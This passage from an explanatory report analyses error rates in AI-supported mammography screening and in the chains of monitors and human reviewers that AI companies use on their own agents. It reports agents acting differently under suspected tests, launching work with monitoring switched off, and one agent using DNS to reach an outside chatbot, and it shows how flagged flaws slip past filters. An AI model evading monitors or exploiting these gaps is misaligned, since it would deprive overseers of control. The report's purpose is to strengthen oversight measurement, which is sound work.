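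| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women recalled, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The software had scored every examination, even when no radiologist saw the score. It rated 59% of the AI-supported examinations as normal, compared with 53% of the others, so the radiologists seem to have used it more on easy cases. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for this and for which radiologists did the reading. The adjustment raised the gain in detection from 8% to 18% and changed the recall rate with AI support from higher than the rate without it to slightly lower.

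To look for remaining bias, the researchers repeated the analysis with a sham intervention that should have had no effect. The estimated effect was reassuringly small, at 0.8%, but its interval ran from about −10% to +12%, so the check can't exclude a bias more than half as large as the reported gain. Some of the researchers work for Vara, the company that makes the software. In situ cancers made up about 0.6 of the 1.0 extra cancers found per 1,000 women, so overdiagnosis is a greater worry here than in MASAI.

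PRAIM is more useful for seeing how people and software work together. When a radiologist judged an examination normal but the software rated it highly suspicious, the software prompted a second look with an alert. Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. The other reader might have found some of those cancers anyway. To know how often radiologists were right to reject the other 1,156 alerts, one would have to follow up the women involved.

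The software also labelled some examinations as normal in the radiologists' worklist. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds reading examinations with that label and 30 seconds reading those with no label or alert. Among examinations the software rated as normal, radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 examinations in the AI group (1.3 per 10,000). In the control group, where nobody could see the rating, they found 25 in 107,164 (2.3 per 10,000). At the control group's rate, the AI group would have found 36 cancers instead of 20.

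Deference to the label would produce such a gap, but so would the radiologists' preference for using the software on easy cases. The numbers are also small enough that the gap could just possibly be due to chance. Even if deference explains the whole gap, 16 missed cancers are far fewer than the 204 found after alerts.

A comparison over time is even weaker evidence. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection in Denmark's programme rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 with AI, while false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. Other changes in the same years, such as in equipment or staff, could have contributed.

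Ciurescu and colleagues pooled the results separately by study design. Detection was 13% higher with AI in three randomised or paired trials (interval from 17% lower to 55% higher) and 22% higher in five non-randomised studies (interval from 8% to 37% higher). They see the larger gain in the non-randomised studies as the pattern that bias would produce. But the second interval lies entirely within the first, and MASAI alone found a gain of 29%, so the comparison provides little evidence about bias. MASAI deserves more weight because it assigned people to the review chains at random.

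### How AI companies review their own agents

No AI company has published a comparable test of the chain that reviews its own agents. Pistillo and colleagues collected what the companies had disclosed by November 2026. Each week, automated monitors on Anthropic's most-used internal platform flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work, or one to two in every 1,000. Further automated filtering and AI summaries reduce these to about 50, which people read. The platform therefore produces 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, and people read at most about one in a million. OpenAI's figures imply that between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 of its internal coding sessions went to further review.

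People read only 1 in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts. This doesn't prove that the review is poor, because most flags may be trivial, but it means that catching serious cases depends almost entirely on whether the filter selects them. If it picked at random, a serious case that the monitors had flagged would have a 0.05% chance of reaching a person.

Published tests cover some of the automated reviewers, but Pistillo and colleagues found no published tests of the human reviewers who come after them in the chain. They report that Anthropic has acknowledged that it did not extensively evaluate its summarising and human-review steps, and that OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

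They propose to measure the whole chain with seeded flaws, such as code changes that contain a hidden way in for an attacker. The evaluator places these across all of the agents' activity, including any part the monitors don't cover, and calculates the share that gets past both the monitors and the people. An invented example with 200 flaws shows why this can differ so much from the separate rates:

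| What happened to the flaw | Number |
|---|---|
| No monitor covered that activity | 20 |
| A monitor read it and passed it | 30 |
| A monitor flagged it, but the filter dropped the flag | 90 |
| A person read it and dismissed it | 15 |
| A person recognised it | 45 |

The monitors read 180 of the 200 flaws and caught 150 of them, or 83%. The filter forwarded 60 of those 150 to people, who recognised 45, or 75%. The other 155 flaws, or 78% of the total, got through. Perfect human reviewers would have caught only 15 more. If the filter had forwarded 80% of the correct flags, people with the same 75% recognition rate would have caught 90 flaws, twice as many.

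Pistillo and colleagues describe a missed flaw as one that neither the monitors nor the people identify. Read literally, this would count as caught the 90 flaws whose flags were dropped, although nobody did anything about them, and the 15 that people dismissed, giving a miss rate of 25%. An evaluator should count a flaw as caught only if a person or program stopped it.

Pistillo and colleagues warn that AI models, too, may behave differently when they suspect a seeded test. The measured miss rate is therefore best read as a minimum, unless the planted flaws are harder to spot than real ones. The test also has to cover unmonitored activity. Pistillo and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's agents had launched work with monitoring switched off. Flaws planted only in monitored work would not reveal such a gap.

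### Catching a danger too late

A reviewer can give the right verdict and still fail to prevent harm. In a September 2026 incident, an OpenAI agent used DNS, the internet's address system, to reach an outside chatbot. According to OpenAI's account, quoted by Pistillo and colleagues, a monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and the run ended 2.5 hours after that.

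In a table of hits and misses, the monitor and the person would each get a hit. But the agent could have kept acting for up to 2 hours and 48 minutes. About nine tenths of that time came after a person had started looking, so a faster monitor would have made almost no difference to the delay.

Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring three delays: from the action to the flag, from the flag to the start of review, and from review to the remedy. Anthropic reports that its reviews almost always take place within a week of the transcript. A week may be soon enough to notice a recurring problem in a model's behavior, but not to stop an agent from deleting a database.

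Delays also grow when many flags arrive at once. A team that reads 50 transcripts a week would need 100 weeks to read 5,000 transcripts flagged in one incident. A company would presumably add staff or read faster in an emergency, but nobody knows how many more mistakes the reviewers would then make.

An evaluator can include delay in the miss rate by setting a deadline for each kind of danger and counting later catches as misses. If people stopped only 30 of the 45 recognised flaws in time, the miss rate in the example would rise from 78% to 85%.

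### Seeding, auditing and retesting

An organisation that relies on a review chain can keep measuring it while it is in use. The organisation should plant dangerous cases where real ones enter, at both busy and quiet times, and record how far each gets and how long that takes. Somebody outside the review team has to keep a list of the planted cases and make sure none of them does real damage.

Planted cases reveal only the kinds of mistake that somebody thought of, so the organisation also needs to audit a random sample of the cases that passed. Often the auditors will find nothing dangerous. The rule of three, used earlier to decide when checking can stop, then gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result. It comes from a short calculation. If a share p of the passed cases is dangerous, the chance of finding none in n random cases is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives

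(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p is about 3 ÷ n when p is small,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. An audit of 30,000 cases with no dangerous one therefore supports a rate below about 1 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. If the auditors find one dangerous case, the limit rises to about 1 in 6,300.

This limit applies to the passed cases and is not a miss rate. Among 10 million passed cases, a rate of 1 in 10,000 would still mean 1,000 dangerous ones. If only 1 in 10,000 incoming cases is dangerous to begin with, a clean audit of 30,000 is compatible with a reviewer who misses every one of them. To show that the miss rate is below a chosen limit, the number of clean cases needed is about

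3 ÷ (base rate × highest acceptable miss rate).

At a miss rate of 10%, this is 30,000 cases for a base rate of 1 in 1,000 and 300,000 for a base rate of 1 in 10,000.

The rule also holds only if the auditors recognise every dangerous case they read. If they catch only half, a clean audit of 30,000 supports a limit of 1 in 5,000. If they catch 13.6%, as the testers in Anthropic's study did, the limit is about 1 in 1,360. Planting some dangerous cases in the audit sample shows what share the auditors catch.

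Thirty thousand careful readings would take 1,000 hours at two minutes each, and a team that reads 50 transcripts a week would need more than 11 years. An organisation can have a program do most of the reading, but it then has to measure what the program misses, particularly if the program resembles the reviewer under audit.

The organisation should repeat the test when it adopts a new model or new instructions, when the mix of cases changes, or when the human reviewers' workload grows. It can run a new program on its stored test cases within hours, adding new cases so that nobody tunes the program to the old ones. Retesting people takes longer, but their ability can change too. In a study Sánchez cites, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before they began using AI routinely, and in 22.4% of those they performed without it afterwards. The drop may have other causes,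 but a hospital that relies on its doctors when the software fails should still check how well they do without it.

### What an error-rate report must state

- Who the human reviewers were, which version of the program was running, and who set its threshold and instructions, and when.
- Where the cases came from, how many were dangerous and how many harmless, and the base rate expected in use.
- Who decided the reference verdicts, what evidence they had, and how long they waited for harm to appear.
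- What each reviewer could see, including any earlier verdict.
- The numbers of catches, misses, false alarms and correct passes, with intervals for the rates.
- The kinds of danger missed and how severe they were.
- For a chain, the share of cases that no reviewer saw, the share of flags that people read, the residual miss rate, and the time from the dangerous act to the remedy.
- Who ran the test, who paid for it, and what has changed since.
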